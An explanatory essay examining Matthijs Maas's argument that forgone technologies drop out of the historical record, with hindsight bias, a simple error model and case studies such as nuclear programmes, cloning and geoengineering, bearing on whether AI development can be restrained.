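# Forgone technologies, missing records and the belief that AI is inevitable

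## What does Maas argue about technologies that were never built?

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people underestimate how often states and other actors have given up promising technologies, partly because a technology that nobody builds leaves so little behind. Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, wrote the essay for Verfassungsblog, a forum of legal scholars. Technological restraint is a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Maas uses its history to question the common belief that somebody will build a powerful invention whatever anyone else decides. That belief makes proposals to slow or stop AI look pointless.

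One of Maas's examples is a set of plans by Edward Teller, a physicist who helped to create the hydrogen bomb, for nuclear weapons with a yield of 10 gigatons. That is equivalent to ten billion tons of TNT, or some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The weapons were never built. Few people have heard of the plans because they left only some documents for specialists, while the Hiroshima bomb left a ruined city, survivors and decades of public argument. Readers who come across the plans may also assume that such a bomb was useless or impossible, and so hardly see abandoning it as a decision. That assumption could be correct, since Maas does not explain in the essay why the plans were abandoned.

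### Terms and setting

Besides restraint, Maas discusses delay, in which a technology arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone intended this. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed such a simple improvement. This is evidence that technologies do not arrive as soon as they become possible. Maas lists six causes of delay and ten groups of deliberate abandonment, but only the abandonments are direct evidence of whether anyone can hold back a technology that others want.

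He also borrows the term "outside view" from the psychology of forecasting. An inside view is based on the plan, the obstacles and the current trends in the case at hand. An outside view sets these aside and uses how often similar cases turned out a certain way. A family planning a new kitchen takes the inside view when it adds up the days each job should need, and the outside view when it asks how long the neighbours' kitchens took. In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a later literature review for the research institute LawAI, Maas quotes the definition by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, who base the outside view on "the statistics of a class of cases". He adds that work on skilled forecasters recommends taking the outside view first and then correcting it with the inside view. For AI this would mean collecting past technologies that were feasible and tempting,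 counting how many of them people gave up, starting from that proportion, and then adjusting for whatever is peculiar to AI. If the count is wrong or the class of cases is badly chosen, the forecast starts from the wrong proportion.

Maas asks whether people could give up a powerful technology if protecting the long-term future required it. The computer scientist Bill Joy raised this question in 2000 in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", about the dangers he expected from emerging technologies, including AI. Joy drew on the history of nuclear and biological arms control, judged that no shield against the new dangers would work, and wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Maas keeps Joy's question, though he considers Joy's account of the particular risks partly outdated.

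In 2022 the usual view was that competition made it impossible to restrain AI. As Maas describes the debate, sceptics thought that a company or state would not hold back alone, since the advantages of advanced AI were too great and a less scrupulous rival would take the lead. They also did not expect many actors to hold back together, because governments would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce a worldwide ban on a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses. Maas's essay was part of a symposium on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Longtermists had a further reason to neglect restraint. They were among the first to warn that AI could be an existential risk, but most of them wanted advanced AI eventually, for the wealth and scientific progress it might bring and for help against other catastrophes. Proposals to avert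 it outright had therefore received little attention.

### The argument in five steps

Maas does not number his reply to the sceptics. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. Unbuilt technologies are less visible than built ones. Maas states this outright. Dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control loom large in memory, while proposals that came to nothing end up as "obscure footnotes". A real act of restraint that drops out of the record or out of memory is a missing case.
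2. People often misread the reasons for dropping a technology as technical failure. Maas states this as well. A state gives up a weapon because of its risks, its cost or moral objections, and later observers conclude that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. That is a misread case.
3. The known frequency of restraint is therefore too low. Maas states this with a hedge: his survey "may be a low estimate", since it contains only what somebody has publicly documented.
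4. Forecasts about AI lean on that frequency. Maas writes only that people extrapolate from the history of technology to AI. The reader must supply the claim that the supposed rarity of restraint is what drives their forecasts.
5. Pessimism about restraining AI should therefore come down somewhat. Maas states this, but the reader must supply the assumption that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for their record to count.

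Adding missing cases to the list does not by itself show that restraint was more frequent, because the frequency also depends on how many feasible and tempting technologies somebody had to decide about. Maas gives no such total in the essay. Forgotten cancellations raise the true frequency above the known one only if cancellations are more likely to be missing from the record than technologies that people went on to build. This is plausible, at least for technologies in public use, such as railways, because people know about them without consulting an archive. The known list must also be reasonably free of false cases, meaning episodes that look like restraint although the technology was unworkable, unwanted or pursued in secret. Maas concedes that in some of his cases the people in charge do seem to have stopped because they thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant,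 and that their exact reasons can be hard to establish.

Maas compares the problem to the "anthropic shadow", an idea from the study of extinction risks. Observers can exist only where no catastrophe has wiped out their ancestors, so their own past makes such catastrophes look rarer than they are. The historical record similarly makes technological restraint look rarer than it is, but this bias can be partly corrected, because historians can sometimes uncover a cancelled programme, whereas an extinction would leave no one to study it.

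The weakest step in the argument is the claim that forecasts about AI rely on how often technologies were forgone in the past. By Maas's own account, the sceptics argue mainly from incentives and the difficulty of enforcing a ban. These are inside-view reasons, and someone could still hold them after learning of fifty forgotten cancellations. The sceptics also cite the mixed record of non-proliferation agreements between rival states, and a corrected historical record would directly weaken that part of their case. It could also weaken the rest indirectly. If the same reasoning about incentives would have predicted that states would build weapons they in fact gave up, it deserves less trust when applied to AI.

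In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas writes that the known record of restraint is imperfect but still better than rational self-interest would lead one to expect, and better than many people expected at the time. This observation rests on the known cases, so it does not depend on missing records. His list of cases is probably also too short, according to the argument about visibility. Maas also finds varied motives for restraint, from infighting and diplomatic haggling to public pressure and treaty commitments. He concludes that if scientific failure is not the only thing that stops a technology, lawyers and policymakers have more places to intervene.

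### How much Maas concludes

When Maas reposted a lightly edited version of the essay for readers concerned with AI risk, he wrote that the history should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraint for future technologies. He added that his analysis did not show that restraining AI would be easy, desirable at present, wise given its consequences, or better than other ways of governing AI. He wrote that "it is not yet my view that restraint is warranted as a strategy", but he thought researchers should explore it.

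The original essay already contained most of this caution. Maas wrote there that history offers no "blueprint for a reliable policy path" and that AI lacks several features that seem to have helped restraint in the past. He called restraint a backup strategy, which he would want if safe alignment (making AI systems reliably act on human values) turned out to be astronomically unlikely.

*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, a series by Maas, compares schools of thought on AI policy. It uses the name "Containing" for restraint, in which actors coordinate so that transformative AI arrives late or never. Maas weakly preferred a mixed portfolio of other approaches by default, with a switch to Containing if successful alignment looked extremely unlikely. He therefore treats whether restraint is possible and whether it is a good idea as separate questions, and a reader could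 accept all five steps and still oppose a pause.

### What became of the argument

The essay grew out of a larger survey. In comments on other researchers' posts, Maas described a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, which he had rated subjectively for how strong the restraint was and how well the case would transfer to advanced AI. He wrote that many still needed "much further analysis and investigation", so the figure is not a count of confirmed cases of restraint. In one undated comment, he expected to turn the project into a paper or post within about a month, and the essay may have been the result.

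Maas returned to the subject in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from November 2023 that organises research on the governance of advanced AI without treating each topic in depth. One entry lists weapon systems, nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified crops among the technologies that regulation, public opposition or historical accident slowed, halted or kept from spreading. Another covers weapons that treaty commitments, institutional infighting or bureaucratic politics helped to cancel. It includes the "continent killer" warheads, and this time Maas hints at a reason for their cancellation. Both entries cite the essay and repeat its cases, but they don't add to its reasoning about missing records, which remains a sketch. Maas also includes temporary and permanent pauses on AI development among the policy proposals he lists, but he does not rank the proposals.

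Nuclear weapons are the one technology for which the review reports both how many states decided against it and how many may have been able to pursue it. Maas reports that 74 states have decided to build or use nuclear reactors, and that 69 of them have at some time seemed potentially able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten acquired them, seven ran a weapons programme and abandoned it, and there is evidence that 14 to 23 others considered the bomb and decided against it. If these groups do not overlap, 21 to 30 out of 31 to 40 known decisions ended without a weapon. The other 29 to 38 capable states have no recorded decision. Some of them surely never considered a bomb, while others may have considered it and left no record, and the figures don't show how many fall into each group. Nuclear weapons are also an unusual case, because treaties, export controls and American pressure all worked against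 their spread.

A footnote in *Advanced AI Governance* complicates the claim that unbuilt technologies are hard to see. In it, Maas quotes his own 2020 dissertation, where he suggested that failed predictions leave "a bigger cultural footprint" than successful ones. The public argues for years about a promised technology that keeps failing to arrive, but has less to argue about when one arrives on schedule or by surprise. People may then come to think that technological predictions are always too optimistic. In both the dissertation and the essay, people remember what was publicized, which is a poor guide to how often things happen. Correcting for the fame of failed predictions should make a reader expect more technologies to arrive, while correcting for forgotten restraint should make the reader expect fewer. Both corrections can be right if the public remembers loudly promised technologies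 and forgets quietly cancelled ones. What people remember would then depend as much on secrecy and publicity as on whether the technology was built.

Maas addresses the inevitability belief more directly in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025). According to LawAI's abstract of the book, people often frame AI as an "uncontrollable wave of technological change", but its trajectory "is not preordained", because governance is a human choice that depends on effective institutions. The abstract focuses on how states and international bodies can govern a changing technology, not on whether they could forgo it. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas defends the project with a historical claim close to the essay's: the conditions for governing technology "have shifted and jumped frequently in the past", sometimes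 beyond what people had thought politically possible, and could do so again.

Maas singles out a footnote in the book on how embargoes by the Liao and Xixia empires kept good warhorses from Northern Song China. He mentions another on whether the Soviet hydrogen bomb might have succeeded even if the United States had never pursued its own. In the embargo, rivals denied a technology to a competitor rather than giving it up themselves. The Soviet example, if anything, supports the sceptics, because if the Soviet bomb had succeeded anyway, American restraint would not have kept the weapon out of the world.

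Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, credits Maas with avoiding "technodeterminism", the idea that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. She finds him less detailed on why actors who profit from opacity or from the speed of technological change would voluntarily accept limits, a question the sceptics of 2022 had also pressed.

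## How do forgone technologies drop out of the record, and how large is the error?

An act of restraint disappears most completely when no public document of it survives. A proposal may be dropped in a meeting that nobody minutes, or recorded only in a file that stays classified. One example is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, which Sandberg mentions in a survey of attempts to control technology in *Differential Technology Development*. The Act lets the US government impose secrecy on patents it considers harmful to national security. Such orders appear to have kept technologies out of the public domain and to have reduced later invention even after the government lifted them. An outsider could not tell whether the people behind a secret patent dropped the idea or went on to build it.

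People also destroy papers because the contents matter. In Res Obscura's *Why they stopped building wooden stupas*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes gaps of months or even years in the letters between the philosopher William James and his wife Alice, probably because she or their children destroyed them. If officials also destroy records of embarrassing weapons projects, the most serious cases of restraint would be among the most likely to disappear from the record. This is a guess, since Breen writes about letters and buildings.

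Documents can also survive without anyone looking for them. When a technology is absent from daily life, a historian may have no reason to suspect that it was ever an option. Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, made this point before Maas did. In a passage quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, Misa writes that we lack a full picture of past alternatives and of how people chose among them. We see only the results and wrongly assume that no other path led to the present. He blames the winners, who write the history "in technology as in war", so that paths not taken "are often suppressed or ignored". This explanation fits a contest between two designs better than it fits restraint, because a weapon that nobody built may have had no winning rival whose supporters wanted its history suppressed.

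Some forgone technologies stay in the record but are misread as technical failures. Disuse is poor evidence that a machine did not work. Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012) reprints a summary of an article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan on why kitchens have electric refrigerators and not gas ones. According to the summary, Cowan's main point was that the world is full of "failed machines" that worked perfectly well. Gas refrigerators lost in the market, so they are not a case of restraint. But a weapon that a government gave up for moral reasons would look just as much like a failure afterwards.

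Historians' vocabulary may add to the confusion. In *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, Gooday complains that historians have not always stated their assumptions when they call a technology a failure. Some treat failures as pathological and quite separate from successes, while others treat them as ordinary steps towards a later success. A workable weapon that a government chose not to build fits neither description.

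The last kind of loss can happen even if the archives are complete. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and broken arms treaties come to mind more easily than weapons nobody built. A minister who relies on memory would therefore miscount forgone technologies, though a historian with all the files might count them correctly.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing how something turned out also makes that outcome seem more likely than it was. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who called the tendency "creeping determinism". Historians had noticed it earlier. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

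Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes and asked the students how probable each had been. One group wasn't told the outcome. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information. Fischhoff could therefore measure how believing in an outcome affected the students' estimates, whether or not it had happened.

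Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, the students who believed that an outcome had happened thought it more probable than the uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one run, the average probability of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. When he told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average rise was still 9.2 points. However, only 2.1% of the students who had learned of an outcome called it inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

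The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. The text said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among uninformed students and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Cases of forgone technologies could be misread in the same way. Most ambitious weapons projects run into engineering trouble, and a reader who knows that a project was cancelled will probably give that trouble more weight than the people in charge did.

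Fischhoff describes another study that is closer to the case of an unbuilt technology. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they actually had. People who once expected a weapon that was never built may likewise come to believe that they never took it seriously.

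None of these experiments was about technology, and attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect (an average of 0.60 standard deviations). The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed, and *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025), which reports the latter, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Psychologists have also found the bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but Fischhoff's figures are a weak guide to its size. The bias can also make restraint seem easier than it was, because someone who knows that a ban held may decide that it was always going to hold.

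### A simple model of the error

A small model shows how these errors combine. The numbers in it are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones. Let *r* be the true share of decisions about feasible, tempting technologies that ended in restraint. Let *d* be the chance that an act of restraint enters the record as restraint. Let *f* be the number of unworkable technologies that people wrongly count as restraint, per real decision. Assume that every technology somebody built is on record. Then:

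Recorded share = (*rd* + *f*) / (*rd* + *f* + 1 − *r*)

The numerator counts everything people regard as restraint, rightly or wrongly, and the denominator is that count plus the technologies that were built. Suppose the true share is 30%.

| Assumption | Calculation | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of restraint is recorded, no false cases | 0.12 / 0.82 | about 15% |
| The same, but people misread a third of the recorded cases | 0.08 / 0.78 | about 10% |
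| 40% recorded, *f* = 0.18 | 0.30 / 1.00 | 30% |
| 40% recorded, *f* = 0.25 | 0.37 / 1.07 | about 35% |

If the record contains no false cases of restraint, the error can be large. Restraint looks half as common as it really is when 60% of cases are missing, and a third as common when a third of the remaining cases are also lost to misreading. But if restraint is very rare in the record, correcting for missing cases can't easily make it common. If the recorded share were 2%, and 40% of cases of restraint reached the record, the true share would be only about 5%. For the true share to be 30%, about 19 in 20 cases of restraint would have to be missing.

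False cases have the opposite effect. The errors cancel when there are as many false cases as missing ones (*f* = *r*(1 − *d*)). If there are more false cases than missing ones, people overestimate restraint. False cases need not be rare, since a project abandoned because it never worked looks much like one abandoned on principle, and a supposed ban may be largely legend. For example, Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing. Motives are also open to dispute. Gietelink Oldenziel, a commenter on Maas's survey, doubts that early electric cars declined because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, and suspects weak batteries were the reason.

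Secret development also inflates the recorded share of technologies that people gave up. Suppose people gave up 30 of 100 technologies and built the other 70. If only 12 of the 30 are on record, the recorded share is 12 out of 82, or about 15%. If five of the 70 were built in secret and everyone believes they were given up, the share rises to 17 out of 82, or about 21%. Each hidden programme adds a false case of restraint and removes a real case of building. Thirteen such programmes would push the recorded share above the true 30%.

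The assumption that every built technology is on record is reasonable for railways but not for the distant past. Maas's *No True Scotland* (2026), an essay on which societies count as evidence about technology, gives the Amazon basin as an example. A priest on a Spanish expedition in 1540–1 described wooden cities stretching for more than a hundred miles, and readers dismissed his account. Disease then killed up to 95% of the basin's people. Over the past forty years archaeologists have found traces of complex societies there, including roads nearly 150 feet wide. If a fifth of built technologies were missing from the record, the 15% in the first row of the table would rise to about 18%. If built and forgone technologies were equally likely to be missing, the losses would not distort the share.

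Missing records therefore do not show whether people underestimate or overestimate restraint. Maas's conclusion holds only if missing and misread cases outnumber false cases and hidden programmes, after allowing for built technologies that have also been forgotten. That may well be true, but showing it requires case-by-case research.

### Is this like the anthropic shadow?

Maas compares the gap in the record to the anthropic shadow, and the arithmetic is the same. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a catastrophe with probability *P* that humanity would survive with probability *Q*. Among worlds that still contain observers, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). This is the formula above without false cases, with *P* in place of *r* and *Q* in place of *d*. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance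 of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Survivors who relied on their own past would put the probability of an eruption at about 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. By comparison, people in the first row of the table underestimate restraint by a factor of about two.

The two gaps have different causes, however, and so need different remedies. Ćirković and colleagues distinguish the shadow from "classical" selection effects, such as the erosion of old craters. The loss of a memo about a cancelled weapon is a classical effect, and historians of technology can respond by searching the archives. Geologists cannot remove the shadow with more digging. They need evidence from outside Earth's own history, such as estimates of how often stars explode, which astronomers can make by watching other galaxies.

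Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, says that in his experience historians can usually find evidence of rejected alternatives if they look, though he admits it does not always survive. His example is wooden military aircraft. By the mid-1930s metal was standard for high-performance designs, and aviation historians had almost completely ignored what happened to wood afterwards. Yet a few engineers kept working with plywood and new synthetic glues and discussed their research openly in trade and technical journals. When aluminium ran short at the start of the Second World War, all the major combatants built wooden aircraft, including the very successful de Havilland Mosquito.

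This is encouraging, though Schatzberg's sample includes only alternatives that he found. Unlike wooden aircraft, a weapon that a minister turned down in conversation has no prototypes or technical literature. More searching also does not always make the count more accurate. A historian who goes through the files for cancelled projects will find some that were never going to work, so *f* may rise along with *d*.

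### The missing denominator

Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people could have built and had to decide about, so nobody can calculate how often they chose not to build. *The universal tech tree*, in Asterisk, describes Étienne Fortier-Dubois's attempt to place every major innovation in history on a timeline, but it includes only technologies that somebody made. Maas's longlist of about 160 candidates covers some of the technologies that people chose not to build. Adding the two lists together would not give the right total, because for many inventions nobody seriously considered holding back. Even if all 160 candidates were genuine, they would make up 44% of all decisions if there were 200 decisions to build, and 7% if there were 2,000.

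The list of unbuilt technologies also has no natural end. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. If all of them counted as forgone, the share of technologies forgone would approach 100% and be uninformative. He thinks it is better to ask which capabilities people can obtain. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve as the switches in a computer, so giving up one of them would not have meant giving up computers. Counting capabilities shortens the list, but the result still depends on the date of the count. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. It would have counted as unbuilt for well over a century, but engineers had built most of it by 1991.

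Counting by technology and counting by state can give opposite answers about how common restraint is. Nuclear weapons count as one technology that was built, but according to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The count by state is more useful for judging whether a particular government might hold back. The count by technology matters more for judging whether a technology can be kept out of the world altogether, since it takes only one builder to introduce it.

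## Do the historical cases show restraint?

Maas's longlist of about 160 candidates needs sorting before anyone can count the cases of restraint. In comments on other researchers' posts, Maas distinguishes restraint chosen by one actor alone, agreed on by several actors, and imposed by outsiders. The sample he published on Verfassungsblog also includes delays that nobody intended. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed the mills. Neural networks may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach to AI.

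A case is good evidence of restraint if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Was the technology feasible at the time, or soon afterwards?
2. Did somebody who could have built it have a strong reason to want it?
3. Did they drop it for some reason other than unworkability or cost?
4. Did the decision last?

Several of the cases Maas classes as deliberate abandonments do badly on this test. He credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. But Sandberg describes the cloud seeding of that time as limited and unreliable, and says militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", a goal well beyond the computers of the day. Maas himself attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft partly to cost.

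Blinding laser weapons, one of Sandberg's examples, are a better case of restraint. The United Nations issued a protocol against them in 1995, when the International Committee of the Red Cross thought they would soon be produced and spread. Even so, Sandberg thinks there is little interest in such weapons, and weapons developers have since produced lasers that dazzle people, which may partly circumvent the ban.

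### Nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons provide the best count, because researchers have examined the states one by one. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found 31 countries that had at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, though another summary of the paper gives 16, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, uses a looser definition. He counts at most 39 states that ever engaged in nuclear activity, whether or not they decided to pursue a bomb, with 28 that abandoned their ambitions and ten that got the weapon.

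Maas's figure of roughly 31 to 38 programmes "undertaken or considered" therefore agrees with the literature, and so does his claim that states abandoned most of them. But in Bleek's count, 14 of the 21 countries that ended without a weapon never launched a programme. Of the 17 countries that did launch one, ten (59%) acquired the bomb.

Some of the efforts that stopped were not clear cases of voluntary restraint. In 2007 the Israeli air force destroyed a suspected secret nuclear installation in Syria. According to *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2011), this probably ended any Syrian programme for a time. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which often appear in lists of states that gave up the bomb, had inherited Soviet weapons. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, notes that Ukraine had no operational control of the weapons on its soil in Soviet times, though it could have developed them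 into an independent programme. Ukraine therefore gave up less than a state with a working nuclear force would have when it agreed in 1994 to hand the weapons to Russia, in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

South Africa is a much clearer case. According to Pelopidas, it had built six bombs and had possessed a working weapon for ten years when it dismantled the arsenal in 1990–91, and Nelson Mandela's government did not reverse the decision.

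The number of nuclear states is also lower than many people expected. In March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy about his hopes for a nuclear test ban after years of failed talks (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). There were then four nuclear powers. Kennedy replied that "by 1970, unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers", and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). Later in the conference he spoke of as many as 25. *World nuclear forces* lists nine in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), fewer than Kennedy had feared for 1970.

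This does not show that Kennedy was wrong, because he was warning about what would follow if diplomacy failed. His warning included the words "unless we are successful", which *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) omits when quoting it. Governments later agreed on a partial test ban and then on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Other forecasts of the period had no such condition. Van der Meer reports that forecasters commonly expected 20 to 25 nuclear states within a few decades, with Sweden, West Germany and Japan among the most likely. He thinks that many forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the desire to have one.

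### Why did the forecasts fail?

Pelopidas blames a habit of thought among nuclear experts. In 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons. The word comes from biology, where cells multiply by dividing, and it suggests that weapons spread by themselves and that each new nuclear state sets off its neighbours. Experts who saw history this way remembered being surprised when a state acquired the bomb but forgot being surprised when a state gave it up. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after international inspections had ended. When no nuclear weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that somebody had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion.

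This supports Maas well, because the subject has unusually thorough records. Experts gave the evidence of restraint too little weight even though it was public.

Pelopidas also checks the biological picture against what states did. More states ended their nuclear activities after acquiring a research reactor than before, although states with more advanced nuclear facilities should have been less willing to stop if technical ability led to weapons. Egypt also gave up its programme, which it should not have done if threatened states always sought the bomb. It started the programme in the 1950s, when its conventional forces were considerably stronger than Israel's, and abandoned it in the early 1970s, after its defeat in the 1967 war, when Israel's nuclear programme was better known and the conventional balance had tipped against Egypt. Some Egyptians believed that Moscow would protect them,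 but President Nasser publicly denied that there was any agreement to do so.

Pelopidas concludes that nuclear weapons have never been intrinsically desirable and that most states never tried to get them, which creates a difficulty for Maas. A government that does not want a bomb is not showing restraint by going without one, so most non-nuclear states are little evidence of restraint. The informative cases are the few states that wanted the weapon enough to start work on it.

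The usual reply to Pelopidas is that alliances and the non-proliferation regime held down the number of nuclear states. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges* calls the treaty a key factor in preventing the expected surge in that number. Van der Meer agrees that the treaty mattered a great deal. When he wrote, only three states had stayed outside it, and only one, North Korea, had signed it and still acquired the bomb. The main suppliers of nuclear technology also restricted exports to states they suspected of seeking weapons. Van der Meer adds that economic and technical barriers must have played some part, and that their effect is hard to separate from the treaty's.

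Pelopidas answers the argument about alliances with counterexamples. Britain and France built bombs although they had an American nuclear guarantee, while Libya and South Africa gave up their weapons or programmes without one. These cases show that a guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, but they don't show whether guarantees made restraint more likely in West Germany or Japan. The treaty was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an excerpt from an essay in Asterisk, compares it to "a white picket fence" because it lacked effective verification and several states with active weapons programmes declined to join. Argentina and Brazil were among the states that stayed out, and neither has nuclear weapons today.

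The forecasts may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Governments created most of these checks because they feared that civilian reactors would lead to bombs, so the fear may have been partly a "self-defeating prophecy". On this view, experts were right about the danger, and policy kept the number of nuclear states low.

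The nuclear record is therefore evidence that a technology can stay in few hands when powerful states work hard to keep it there. Those states kept their own arsenals, so the record does not show that the world can do without a weapon it knows how to build. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* points out that the number of countries with the bomb has never been higher, even though almost all the others that considered building one stopped. Restraint is also not necessarily permanent. Sweden, one of the standard examples, supported nuclear disarmament for decades, but DW reported in 2026 that Swedish nuclear policy had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and Sweden joined NATO. Sweden now relies more on its allies' weapons, which is still far from building its own.

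### Electric cars, firearms, printing and cloning

In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. One critic blamed their decline on weak batteries rather than the masculine image of petrol cars, noting that the energy density of batteries had improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another commenter replied that the two causes are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank. Either way, buyers chose one working product over another, and nobody decided that the world should do without electric cars. Electric cars later came back, so this is at most a case of delay.

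The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from the early 17th century to 1868, supposedly banned firearms for 250 years. Maas mentions the ban in a single phrase, as a delay caused by government policy. Whether it counts as restraint depends on how complete the ban was and whether the rulers still had much use for guns in a country largely at peace. If they had little use for them, the ban does not show restraint, however long it lasted.

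Such caution is reasonable because other famous bans look like weaker examples of restraint on inspection. Sandberg suspects that the story of a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing may come more from Europeans trying to explain the empire's supposed backwardness than from Ottoman policy, which was complex. He has similar doubts about the Chinese bans on overseas trade between 1371 and 1727. Their purposes ranged from fighting pirates to managing tributary trade, and their strictness varied between dynasties. Stories about a civilisation renouncing a technology are easy to remember and repeat, so they may end up on lists of restraint more often than they should.

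Human cloning is a better example of a failed prediction. Soon after researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf, who reread old issues of the technology magazine WIRED for a book, found that between 1997 and 2002 it repeatedly presented human cloning as inevitable. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human, wrote in a 1998 essay for the magazine, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in 2001 predicted a human clone within 12 months, but none has appeared.

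Sandberg thinks the bans on reproductive cloning succeeded only because hardly anyone wanted it. Karpf emphasises money, institutions and the difficulty of the science. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts, and a secret university team would have had to deceive its ethics board and risk every member's career on similar odds. Private investors rarely pay for basic research with such uncertain results. The two explanations are compatible, but both make cloning a weak case of restraint, because demand was low and feasibility unproven. Cloning is stronger evidence against the claim that someone will always go ahead.

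The Soviet biological weapons programme is a false case of restraint. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons, but secretly kept developing them. Anyone judging by treaty membership in 1980 would have counted it among the states that had given them up. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says the programme is the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something most people considered unethical.

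### Three technologies with a price on them

AI Impacts tried to measure how strong the temptation was in three other cases. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This excludes inventions that their owners abandoned out of self-interest.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main beneficiaries |
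|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | The whole world; a large country might gain about $10 billion a year |
| Nuclear power in the US, replacing coal | $16 billion a year in generating costs, $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 lives | Electricity users, and people who breathe the air |
| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Mostly the public |

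AI Impacts' geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), covers spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The direct cost would be about $1–10 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the estimated benefit. Before 2006, publishing on the subject was taboo, and scientists produced one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed 50. Researchers have also attempted two outdoor experiments since 2010, but opposition from environmental groups and reluctance from funding agencies helped prevent both.

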